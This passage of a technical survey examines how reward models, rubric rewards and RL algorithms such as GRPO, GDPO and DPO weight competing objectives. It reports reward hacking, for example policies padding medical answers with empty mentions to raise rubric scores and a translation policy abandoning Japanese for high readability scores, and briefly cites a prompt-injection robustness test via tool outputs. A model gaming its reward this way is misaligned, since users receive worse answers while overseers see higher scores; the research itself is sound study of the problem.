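where $g_i(x)$ is the gate's weight for objective $i$ and $r'_i$ is that objective's score after a correction for length. The trade-off rate between two objectives is the ratio of their gate weights, so it can change from prompt to prompt. If the gate gives safety 0.5 and helpfulness 0.2 on a dangerous request, a point of safety makes up for 2.5 points of helpfulness. On a mathematics problem, the gate could give safety almost no weight.

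Most of the objectives correlated strongly with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues corrected for length. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each objective, choosing the multiple that brought its correlation with verbosity to zero on a reference dataset. The correction also removes any real tendency for longer answers to be more helpful, and the correlation may return on different data.

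ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its encoder. ArmoRM also learned from extra ratings, so the gain doesn't show that naming the objectives helped. ArmoRM is also harder to summarize, because its score for any one prompt is a weighted sum of the encoder's features, but the gate changes the weights from prompt to prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, therefore treats ArmoRM's average reward direction as only an approximation.

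### Rubric rewards

A rubric reward replaces predicted ratings with a judge's verdicts. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each prompt its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. A language model acting as the judge decides whether the response meets each one, and the reward is a normalized weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}.$$

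Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 and does not affect which response to a prompt scores highest. But it does make one criterion worth 1/7 of the reward in an equally weighted rubric of seven and only 1/20 in a rubric of twenty. (Training algorithms often normalize rewards again.)

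Gunjal and colleagues had language models write the rubrics from reference answers and label each criterion. They set the weights at 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for "pitfall", which covers mistakes to avoid. The trade-offs are visible in these weights. Meeting four optional criteria, worth 1.2 in total, makes up for missing an essential one, but meeting three, worth 0.9, does not.

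Other rubrics give mistakes negative weights. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a response that avoids a mistake earns the absolute value of that mistake's weight. Subtracting that value from responses that make the mistake would rank the responses to a prompt in the same order, because every score before normalization would be lower by the same amount.

Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single score, which they call implicit aggregation. Policies trained this way did best overall, but nobody can read their trade-offs from a list of weights.

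### Splitting a criterion

The way a rubric divides quality into criteria sets a trade-off, even if every criterion has the same weight. Suppose a rubric contains only "correct" and "clear". An answer that is correct but unclear scores 1/2, and so does one that is clear but wrong. If "clear" is split into "uses plain words", "has a logical order" and "defines technical terms", and the unclear answer meets none of these while the clear one meets all three, the scores become 1/4 and 3/4. Clarity then counts three times as much as correctness, without anyone having chosen that weighting.

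Giving each of the new criteria a weight of 1/3 restores the tie. The same kind of adjustment made recoding harmless for a finished reward model, but weighting every criterion equally omits it. Even with the adjustment, the split changes the scores of answers that meet only some of the new criteria. An answer that meets two of the three might have failed "clear" before, but now gets two thirds of the credit for clarity.

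People who choose the weights themselves don't reliably make this adjustment. Decision analysts use value trees, which break a goal into objectives and each objective into attributes. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight trees with the same three objectives, divided into three, four, five or six attributes. The parts of the tree described in more detail received significantly more weight. The effect appeared with several weighting methods, though it was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived weights from judgements of whole options.

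One explanation is that people start from equal weights and adjust too little. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* bases a model on this assumption. Suppose someone thinks correctness and clarity each deserve a weight of 0.5, but clarity is split into three attributes. Equal weights across the four attributes would give correctness 0.25. If this person adjusts only halfway to 0.5, correctness ends up at 0.375 and the three clarity attributes share the remaining 0.625.

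In a 1998 dissertation, *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen objected that the early splitting experiments, all on students, drew conclusions about individuals from group averages. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, add that averages tend towards equal weights. A new experiment found that splitting changed individuals' weights, but in both directions. Pöyhönen attributes this to people choosing numbers that reflect little more than the order of the attributes, and to the method then normalizing those numbers to add up to 1.

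For example, someone who ranks correctness above clarity might give them 20 and 10 points, so clarity gets a third of the weight. If clarity is split into three parts, the same person might give correctness 40 points and the parts 30, 20 and 10, which raises clarity's share to 60%. But someone who ranks clarity first, with 20 of the 30 points, might rank each of its two parts below correctness after a split. With 30 points for correctness and 20 and 10 for the parts, clarity's share falls from two thirds to half. Splitting an attribute can therefore raise or lower its share when a person sets the weights, but always raises it when the weights are equal.

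### Rules for combining criteria

A weighted sum is compensatory, meaning that meeting one criterion can make up for missing another. Suppose a user reports chest pain and the rubric has five equally weighted criteria: the response tells the user to call emergency services, lists warning signs, explains possible causes, describes tests and recommends lifestyle changes. A long answer that meets all but the first criterion scores higher than a short answer that meets only the first two.

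We can compare several ways of combining the same verdicts:

| Rule | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Two groups, each of which must hold completely | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| One group, which must hold completely | 0 | 0 |
| Veto if the emergency advice is missing | 0.40 | 0 |
| Dependency graph, weak prerequisite | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Dependency graph, strong prerequisite | 0.40 | 0.16 |

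One group contains the criteria for emergency advice and warning signs, and the other contains the remaining three. Grouping removes the long answer's credit for warning signs, but the long answer still wins because the groups' scores are added together. Requiring all five criteria prevents success on some from making up for failure on others, but both answers then score zero, so a policy learns nothing from comparing them.

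Under a veto, an answer that lacks the emergency advice can't make up for it on other criteria. A dependency graph is a softer version of this idea. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, link criteria that depend on one another and reduce a criterion's credit when its prerequisite fails. In the table, the other four criteria all depend on the emergency advice. When an answer lacks that advice, they keep 60% of their credit if the link is weak and 20% if it is strong. Only the strong link puts the short answer ahead.

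Grouping also changes how much reward a policy gains by improving. Suppose a group has three criteria, which a policy meets independently with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Raising one of these probabilities increases the expected reward in proportion to the chance that the policy meets the other two criteria. That chance is 0.81 for the hard criterion and 0.18 for each easy one, so the same improvement adds 4.5 times as much reward on the hard criterion as on an easy one. In an equally weighted sum, it would add the same amount on any of the three.

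### Protocol-level rubrics

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) tested how much the rule for combining rubric criteria into a reward matters in practice. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical prompts whose rubrics typically had 20 to 30 criteria. They varied the rule and kept the prompts, criteria and optimizer the same.

They measured the policies' coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each case, the kind of score that training raises. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that reflect a consensus of physicians, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged both. The table shows averages over three training runs of the smaller model.

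| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 |

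Protocol-level rubrics rewrite each checklist as two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. Each group also specifies a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the policy trained on a weighted sum wrote a 10,900-character response that failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. The policy trained on protocol-level rubrics wrote 5,300 characters and met both criteria.

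The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases to see how the rewards would change. On a 100-point scale, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, while a paraphrase changed it by about 1 point. One empty mention was therefore enough to offset the loss of the key recommendation. Grouping the original criteria removed the gain from naming an item, but deleting the key recommendation still lowered the reward by only 0.8 points, and by 2.2 with protocol-level rubrics.

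Every run with grouped criteria had higher appropriateness than every run with the weighted sum, which is strong evidence that aggregation affects what a policy learns. The evidence for requiring all the criteria in a group to hold is weaker, because one overall score and a version that gave partial credit for each group both did about as well as protocol-level rubrics. In all three, the judge no longer scored each criterion separately. Grouping therefore changed how the judge evaluated responses as well as how the scores were combined, since the judge read a group and gave one verdict on it. Multiplying the original verdicts on separate criteria would isolate the effect of requiring them all to hold.

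Grouping the original criteria recovered only 8.9 of the 28.1 points that appropriateness had lost. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the earlier *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* attributed a similar decline to rubrics that leave out important failures. The new results partly support that explanation too, and a missing criterion appears to be a separate problem from a compensatory sum. Adding one criterion, which required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user, raised appropriateness under the weighted sum from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. Adding it to protocol-level rubrics raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1.

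The results also vary by subject. In science, regrouping or rewording the criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for protocol-level rubrics. In creative and practical writing, even the weighted sum improved appropriateness.

### Focal reward and graphical aggregation

Weights can also change during training. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shifts weight towards criteria that a policy's responses don't yet satisfy. For each prompt, it calculates $P_k$, the average score on criterion $k$ as a fraction of the maximum, counting high-reward responses more. It then multiplies the criterion's original weight by roughly $(1-P_k)^2$ and rescales the weights so that their total stays the same.

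If clarity and correctness start with equal weights, and responses average 90% on clarity and 40% on correctness, the factors are 0.01 and 0.36. A point of correctness is then worth 36 points of clarity. This rate falls again as correctness improves.

Huang and colleagues compared this method with fixed weights, a veto rule and a rule that emphasizes the lowest-scoring criterion, using three models and six benchmarks. The better of their two versions beat the best of the other rules in all 18 comparisons, with average gains of 1.4 to 2.5 points. On general prompts, a Qwen2.5 model passed 47.4% of the hard criteria, up from 39.2% with fixed weights, and did about as well on the easy criteria as it did with fixed weights. But the method also raises the weight of criteria that go unsatisfied because they are trivial, badly written or impossible to meet.

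Lv and colleagues' graphs use information about how criteria relate instead of how well the policy is doing. A language model draws each graph once, before training. If $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, the adjusted score is

$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big[\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big],$$

where $j$ runs over the criteria that $i$ depends on, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that $i$ keeps if $j$ fails. The share is 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 when $i$ applies only if $j$ holds. For example, a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer should apply only if the response gives medical advice.

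A Qwen2.5 policy trained with this method averaged 72.6 across medical, writing and legal benchmarks, compared with 66.4 for a weighted sum and 64.0 for hard gating, which removes all of a criterion's credit when its prerequisite fails. In a separate test on medical prompts, a graph with randomly rewired links did slightly worse than no graph, so it matters which criteria are linked. Writing the same dependencies into the wording of the criteria and then using a weighted sum produced about half of the gain. People compared 250 pairs of responses and, excluding ties, preferred the graph-trained policy's response 72.9% of the time.

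Hard rules did worse than weighted sums in both of these papers, but groups of criteria that must all be met did better in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Errors by the judge may explain part of the difference. Suppose the reward combines five separate verdicts, and the judge recognizes each satisfied criterion 90% of the time, independently. A response that meets all five criteria then passes only 59% of the time. Errors don't compound this way when the judge gives a single verdict on the whole group. The papers also measured success differently. Most of Lv and colleagues' benchmark scores resemble coverage, which rose in the medical experiment even as appropriateness fell, so those scores may not show the same damage.

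### Are named criteria transparent?

Rubrics make some trade-offs visible. A developer can count how many optional criteria outweigh an essential one, notice when a quality such as clarity appears three times, and see which criterion a response failed. Wang and colleagues argue similarly that if 60% of a response's ArmoRM score came from its length, a developer could see this and correct it.

A judge is itself a language model, and it applies each criterion using features it has learned. The effect of an edit on the reward therefore depends on both the written weights and how strongly the edit changes the judge's verdicts, much as a trade-off rate in an ordinary reward model depends on both the head and the encoder. ArmoRM's objectives are also directions in a learned representation, and their correlation with verbosity shows that a score named "helpfulness" can partly measure length.

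*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* contains direct evidence for the objection. Two judges scored the same untrained and trained models on the same physician criteria. Training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores, but by 8.2 points in those of Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge. For about 45% of these criteria, Doubao-lite passed the trained policy's response and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it. This may also explain why giving critical criteria more weight did not help, since a larger weight has little effect if the training judge already passes advice buried in a long answer.

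The added criterion about scope and suitability also behaved differently from its description, penalizing extra material much more than missing advice. The training judge marked it unmet for 54% of the untrained model's answers. Deleting the key sentence from each answer raised that share only to 57%, but adding terms from the rubric raised it to 82%.

Some newer methods are also less transparent. Focal reward moved two different sets of starting weights to nearly the same final weights (cosine similarity of about 0.9), so the developer's chosen weights had limited influence on the trade-off. A single overall score leaves the weighting entirely to the judge.

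A rubric is still less opaque than a single learned score, because people can check a judge's verdicts one criterion at a time. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged responses on HealthBench's consensus criteria, its average agreement with physicians' labels (balanced F1) was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. On criteria about complex responses, it scored only 0.45, compared with 0.57 for the physicians. A developer who sees such a gap knows which criteria to reword or give to another judge.

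## How training a policy makes a trade-off decisive

A policy learns to write whatever its reward model or rubric scores highest, and a narrow lead can be enough to decide which kind of answer it writes. Two reward models that disagree only slightly about a pair of answers can therefore produce policies that behave in nearly opposite ways.

### From a narrow lead to near certainty

In RLHF, the policy $\pi$ maximizes its average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

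$$\max_\pi \; E_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot help, so $r(x,y) - \lambda \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ must be the same for every response. Rearranging gives the formula behind the earlier comparison of Gemma and Llama, with $1/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$:

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

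*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and describes it as an exponential tilt of the starting policy. For any two responses A and B,

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\lambda}.$$

In the accuracy-and-length example, the original encoding put response A ahead by 0.5, and stretching length put B ahead by 0.7. Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to write either response, and $\lambda = 0.1$. A policy trained on the reward from the original encoding is then $e^5 \approx 148$ times as likely to write A as B. With length stretched, the trained policy is $e^7 \approx 1{,}097$ times as likely to write B as A.

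The reward models themselves differ much less. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first one's scores predict that 62% of annotators prefer A, and the second one's predict that 67% prefer B. If the two responses are equally likely before training, the trained policy's odds of writing A rather than B are the predicted odds that an annotator prefers A, raised to the power $1/\lambda$. With the first reward model, the policy would write A 62% of the time at $\lambda = 1$, but at $\lambda = 0.1$ it writes A 99.3% of the time.

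The starting policy also matters. If it wrote B 1,000 times as often as A, the trained policy would still write B about 7 times as often as A, despite A's lead of 0.5.

A real language model can't represent every distribution, so training may not reach this optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the case where a response is either valid or invalid. The ideal policy keeps the starting model's variety among valid answers, but the network may be unable to represent that policy. It can easily represent one that puts nearly all the probability on a single valid answer, so the paper predicts that a weak penalty will push the policy towards fewer and fewer answers. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 8B policy on a quality reward alone, and its average number of distinct answers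 on a diversity benchmark fell from 5.28 to 2.08.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward creates the pressure to collapse and that the penalty only opposes it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, so that the policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. This is hard to apply to a Bradley–Terry reward model, because its zero point is arbitrary. Two answers that score 1 and 2 would appear one third and two thirds of the time, but adding 10 to both scores would make them appear about equally often.

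### Choosing the best of several samples

Best-of-n selection uses a reward model without further training. The policy writes $n$ responses, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. If A and B are equally likely and A scores higher, the system returns B only when all $n$ samples are B. With eight samples, the odds are 255 to 1 in favour of A.

Here the size of the lead doesn't matter. A reward model that puts A ahead by 0.01 produces the same odds as one that puts A ahead by 5, and one that puts B ahead by 0.01 reverses them. This helps explain why the almost equally accurate reward models in Eisenstein and colleagues' study so often chose different responses.

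Best-of-$n$ selection is less powerful when the favoured response is rare, because it can multiply a response's probability by at most $n$. If the policy writes A only 1% of the time, the best of 16 samples is A about 15% of the time. Under the KL-penalized optimum, a reward lead of 0.5 with $\lambda = 0.1$ would raise that 1% to 60%.

### Weight times spread

An attribute's influence on the outcome depends on its weight and on how much it varies among the responses the policy can produce. Suppose the reward is the earlier $r = 0.5a + 0.4m$, and that accuracy $a$ and warmth $m$ vary independently across the policy's responses, with normal distributions and standard deviations of 1 and 2 points. Choosing the highest-reward response out of 16 raises accuracy by an average of 0.9 points and warmth by 3.0. Warmth rises more, despite its smaller weight, because it varies more. The KL-penalized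 optimum raises the two attributes in the same ratio.

The same thing happens when developers add separate rewards. Suppose two independent rewards have equal weights and standard deviations of 0.5 and 2. Their variances are 0.25 and 4, so the narrow reward contributes about 6% of the total variance. If both are normally distributed, they rank the two responses in opposite orders in half of all random pairs. The narrow reward determines the final order in 8% of all pairs, and the wide one in the other 42%. The narrow reward would need four times the weight to have equal influence.

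An attribute that every sample satisfies has no influence, whatever its weight. Suppose a developer awards 100 points for avoiding insults and the policy never writes any. Every response gets the 100 points, so the ranking stays the same and the points cancel in the formula for the optimum. The rule starts to matter only if training leads the policy to write insults.

Li and colleagues avoid the problem of unequal scales by multiplying a quality reward by a diversity score instead of adding them. Quadrupling every diversity score then quadruples every product, so the ranking stays the same. Their policy gave 5.49 distinct answers on average and also did better than the quality-only policy on tests of quality. But multiplying the scores still sets a trade-off between quality and diversity, and adding a constant to either score changes it.

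### Group-relative policy optimization

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for training policies. It works as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, often between 4 and 16.
2. One or more rewards score each response, and the algorithm adds the scores to get a total $R_j$ for response $j$.
3. The algorithm compares each total with the rest of the group to get an advantage, $A_j = (R_j - \operatorname{mean}(R))/\operatorname{std}(R)$.
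4. It makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. It limits the size of each update and usually adds a KL penalty.

Even when there is only one reward, dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the advantages as large in a group whose scores differ by a few hundredths as in one whose scores differ by several points. So when a reward model scores responses almost equally, GRPO still pushes the policy towards the slightly higher-scoring ones as hard as it would if the gaps were large. Li and colleagues drop this division because it amplifies noise in continuous rewards.

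With several rewards, the ones that vary most dominate. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that with a very large group, the correlation between reward $i$ and the advantage is

$$\operatorname{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{k\neq i}\operatorname{Cov}(R_i,R_k)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is that reward's standard deviation and $\sigma$ is the total's. For independent rewards this is just $\sigma_i/\sigma$. With standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, the correlations are 0.24 and 0.97.

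They saw the consequences when they trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy and the other measured readability. The readability reward varied more. Training with GRPO raised a Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. The model eventually stopped writing Japanese and wrote simplified English instead, and one such output scored 0.99 for readability. A language model judge chose the trained model's translations over the original model's only 35.6% of the time.

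### Normalizing each reward separately

MO-GRPO, Ichihara and colleagues' alternative, normalizes each reward within the group before adding them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, do the same but allow different weights:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{R_{k,j} - \operatorname{mean}(R_k)}{\operatorname{std}(R_k)}.$$

In MO-GRPO every $w_k$ is 1. GDPO also normalizes the resulting advantages across the whole training batch, so that adding rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

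To compare the methods, suppose four responses cover every combination of accurate or inaccurate and warm or cold. Accuracy earns 1 point and warmth earns 4, so their standard deviations are again 0.5 and 2. The table also includes CorrGRPO, which divides GRPO's total by a different number.

| Response | Total reward | GRPO | MO-GRPO, or GDPO before its batch step | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
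| Accurate and warm | 5 | 1.21 | 2 | 1.77 |
| Inaccurate and warm | 4 | 0.73 | 0 | 1.06 |
| Accurate and cold | 1 | −0.73 | 0 | −1.06 |
| Inaccurate and cold | 0 | −1.21 | −2 | −1.77 |

GRPO encourages the inaccurate, warm response and discourages the accurate, cold one. Separate normalization treats the two as equally good.

In the Japanese translation task, MO-GRPO raised the Llama model's accuracy score slightly, to 0.66, and its readability score to 0.69. The judge preferred its translations over the original model's in 68.8% of comparisons. A similar experiment in Chinese suggests that adding a large penalty to the reward for writing in another language can work almost as well. Without the penalty, 68.7% of outputs were not in Chinese after training with GRPO, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO. With the penalty, GRPO's share fell to 1.2%, and the judge preferred its translations over the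 original model's in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO.

Liu and colleagues argue for separate normalization on different grounds. GRPO gives two responses with total rewards of 0 and 1 the same pair of advantages as two responses with totals of 0 and 2, although meeting two requirements is better than meeting one. GDPO gives larger advantages when the totals are 0 and 2. In a test of calling software tools, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 32.8% accuracy after GDPO and 30.2% after GRPO. In mathematics, the training used one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 29.4% on AIME, a difficult competition, after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. It had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO mainly preserved its accuracy while cutting the share of over-long answers from 91.5% to 6.5%.

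Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, apply GDPO's method to image captions, with continuous rewards for correctness, coverage and language, and report better results than with GRPO. They also prove that GRPO cannot distinguish responses with the same total reward, which they regard as a flaw. But if a developer chose the weights to express a trade-off, responses with equal totals should count equally, and normalizing each reward separately replaces that trade-off with a different one.

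### A trade-off that shifts during training

When rewards are normalized separately, the trade-off between them depends on what the policy currently writes. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that, with the group statistics held fixed, GDPO in effect gives reward $k$ a weight of $w_k/\sigma_k(x)$ on prompt $x$, where $\sigma_k(x)$ is the reward's standard deviation within the group.

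Suppose a policy writes 16 answers to a mathematics problem, half of them correct and half under the length limit. Both rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, so with equal weights, meeting the limit is worth as much as being correct. Later, half the answers are still correct but 15 of the 16 are under the limit. The length reward's standard deviation has dropped to 0.24, and meeting the limit is now worth about twice as much as being correct. Once all 16 answers meet it, the length reward contributes nothing. (With only four answers per prompt, as Olaleye and colleagues point out, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no reward barely changes unless it is zero.)

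Continuous rewards can shift the trade-off much further. If the policy's answers are about equally warm and a reward model's warmth scores differ only by noise, dividing the scores by their tiny standard deviation gives that noise as much influence as real differences in accuracy.

One way to keep the trade-off steady is to measure each reward's spread once, before training, and use those values throughout. When Ichihara and colleagues tried this for translation, the policy no longer sacrificed accuracy for readability, and it did almost as well as with MO-GRPO. This suggests a sensible scale matters more than normalizing within every group. But the spreads differed between kinds of text, so values from one dataset may not suit another.

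Equal influence can also be the wrong goal. In another experiment, Ichihara and colleagues rewarded a Qwen model for two conflicting aims: a high reward-model score and matching the length of a reference answer. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged, with the reward-model score moving from 5.55 to 5.51 and the length score from 0.42 to 0.44. The researchers consider this the best outcome, but a developer who cared more about the reward-model score would have gained nothing from the training. They acknowledge that equal weights are a problem when one objective, such as safety, should take priority over another, such as style.

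Even changing an explicit weight may have little effect on the policy. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with different weights on the length reward. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 produced a clear increase. Staying under the limit was easy, so the policy did it at almost any weight. As with the choice of flights, changing the trade-off rate has no effect until it makes another option best.

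Liu and colleagues had more success when they gave the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With this reward, lowering the weight on length steadily increased the share of over-long answers, as a developer would expect.

### Correlated rewards

When two rewards overlap, their sum counts the shared information twice, even if each reward is normalized separately. If one reward measures whether an answer is clear and another whether it is easy to read, adding them gives clarity roughly double weight. Olaleye and colleagues tried to correct for this by whitening the rewards, which removes the correlations between them, before adding them.

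Whitening is meant to respect the developer's weights, but with weights of 1 and 0.3, it makes the smaller weight negative whenever the correlation between the rewards exceeds 0.55. In one mathematics experiment, the rewards for accuracy and formatting had a correlation of about 0.98. Whitening changed their weights from 1 and 0.3 to 2.94 and −2.01, and the policy learned to avoid the correct format. Its average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

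CorrGRPO uses correlations in a different way. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, start from the fact that the variance of a total is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts. They replace these with correlations:

$$A_j = \frac{\sum_k \big(R_{k,j} - \operatorname{mean}(R_k)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_k\sum_l \rho_{kl}} + \varepsilon}.$$

Here $\rho_{kl}$ is the correlation between rewards $k$ and $l$ within the group, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the paper's example, four responses receive three rewards. Two of the rewards have a correlation of 0.98, while the third varies about nine times as much and has a correlation of only 0.11 with each of them. The third reward accounts for 91.1% of the total variance, so it largely determines GRPO's denominator. In CorrGRPO's denominator, every reward counts equally except for the effect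 of its correlations.

The numerator, however, is the same as GRPO's. In this example CorrGRPO multiplies every advantage by about 1.7, so the reward with the wide spread dominates the ranking as much as it does under GRPO. Hu and colleagues prove that, apart from the KL penalty, their method never changes the direction of a group's contribution to the policy update, only its size. CorrGRPO therefore doesn't change the trade-off within each prompt, but it does change how much each prompt counts in training.

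CorrGRPO still did better than GRPO in most of their tests. On programming benchmarks, average success rose by between 0.8 and 4.2 percentage points across four model sizes. In a test of whether a 7-billion-parameter agent followed malicious instructions hidden in its tools' outputs, attacks succeeded 6.2% of the time after CorrGRPO and 13.5% after GRPO. Since CorrGRPO doesn't rebalance rewards within a prompt, something else must explain the gains. In the programming task, the weighted rewards all have small standard deviations, so CorrGRPO usually shrinks the advantages, which would make any KL penalty relatively stronger. Hu and colleagues also report that policies trained with CorrGRPO often kept more of their variety, which may have helped them find better answers.

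### The policy's own starting point

Two policies can end up with different trade-offs even if they train on the same reward model. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, measured this with a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. A speaker has to tell someone what they thought of, say, a cake that deserved one star out of five. The options are four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing". The model assumes that the speaker picks description $u$ with probability

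$$P(u) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\omega_{\text{inf}} U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}} U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}} U_{\text{pre}}]\big).$$

The informational utility $U_{\text{inf}}$ is higher when a listener could work out the true rating, and the social utility $U_{\text{soc}}$ is higher when the listener would infer a better rating. The presentational utility $U_{\text{pre}}$ measures how well the description conveys a particular balance $\phi$ between honesty and kindness, where $\phi = 1$ is purely informative and $\phi = 0$ is purely kind. The weights $\omega$ are the speaker's trade-offs, and $\alpha$ controls how consistently the speaker picks the best option, much as $1/\lambda$ does for a trained policy.

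Murthy and colleagues fitted these numbers to language models' choices at regular points during training. Their eight configurations combined two base models (Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both already instruction-tuned), two preference datasets (UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF) and two algorithms (direct preference optimization and proximal policy optimization, or PPO). PPO is an older algorithm related to GRPO, but it estimates the expected reward with a separate network instead of a group average.

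The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Training on HH-RLHF led to more weight on social utility than training on UltraFeedback did, but the difference between the base models remained. With either dataset and either algorithm, Qwen ended with more weight on informational utility and less on presentational utility than Llama did.

All the PPO runs used ArmoRM as their reward model, so differences between reward models can't explain why Qwen and Llama still differed. The policy's starting point must have mattered. The shared reward model may also have had some effect, because $\phi$ ended near 0.7 in all four PPO configurations, whereas with direct preference optimization it approached 1 for Qwen and stayed lower for Llama.

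The PPO runs used a KL coefficient of only 0.001. At the theoretical optimum, even a reward lead of 0.01 would then multiply the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the starting policy would hardly matter. The lasting difference therefore suggests that the policies were still well short of the optimum after one pass over the data. They may also have learned similar behaviour on the training prompts but applied it differently to questions about cakes and poems. Either way, a reward model's trade-offs don't fully determine those of the policy.

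### Direct preference optimization

In direct preference optimization (DPO), one network is both the policy and the reward model. The comparison of Gemma and Llama treated the log ratio of two models' probabilities as a reward. DPO does the same with the policy and its starting model, so the reward is $\lambda \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels, and the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

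$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

Training on this loss makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other than it was under the starting model. The policy doesn't need to generate responses during training, so the spread that matters is the spread in the preference pairs.

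If the policy could represent any distribution over responses, direct preference optimization (DPO) would give the same result as training a separate reward model and optimizing it fully. Real policies can't, so DPO can only learn rewards that the policy can express. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO finds the closest of these to the true reward. Which reward counts as closest depends on how often each pair of responses is compared in the dataset.

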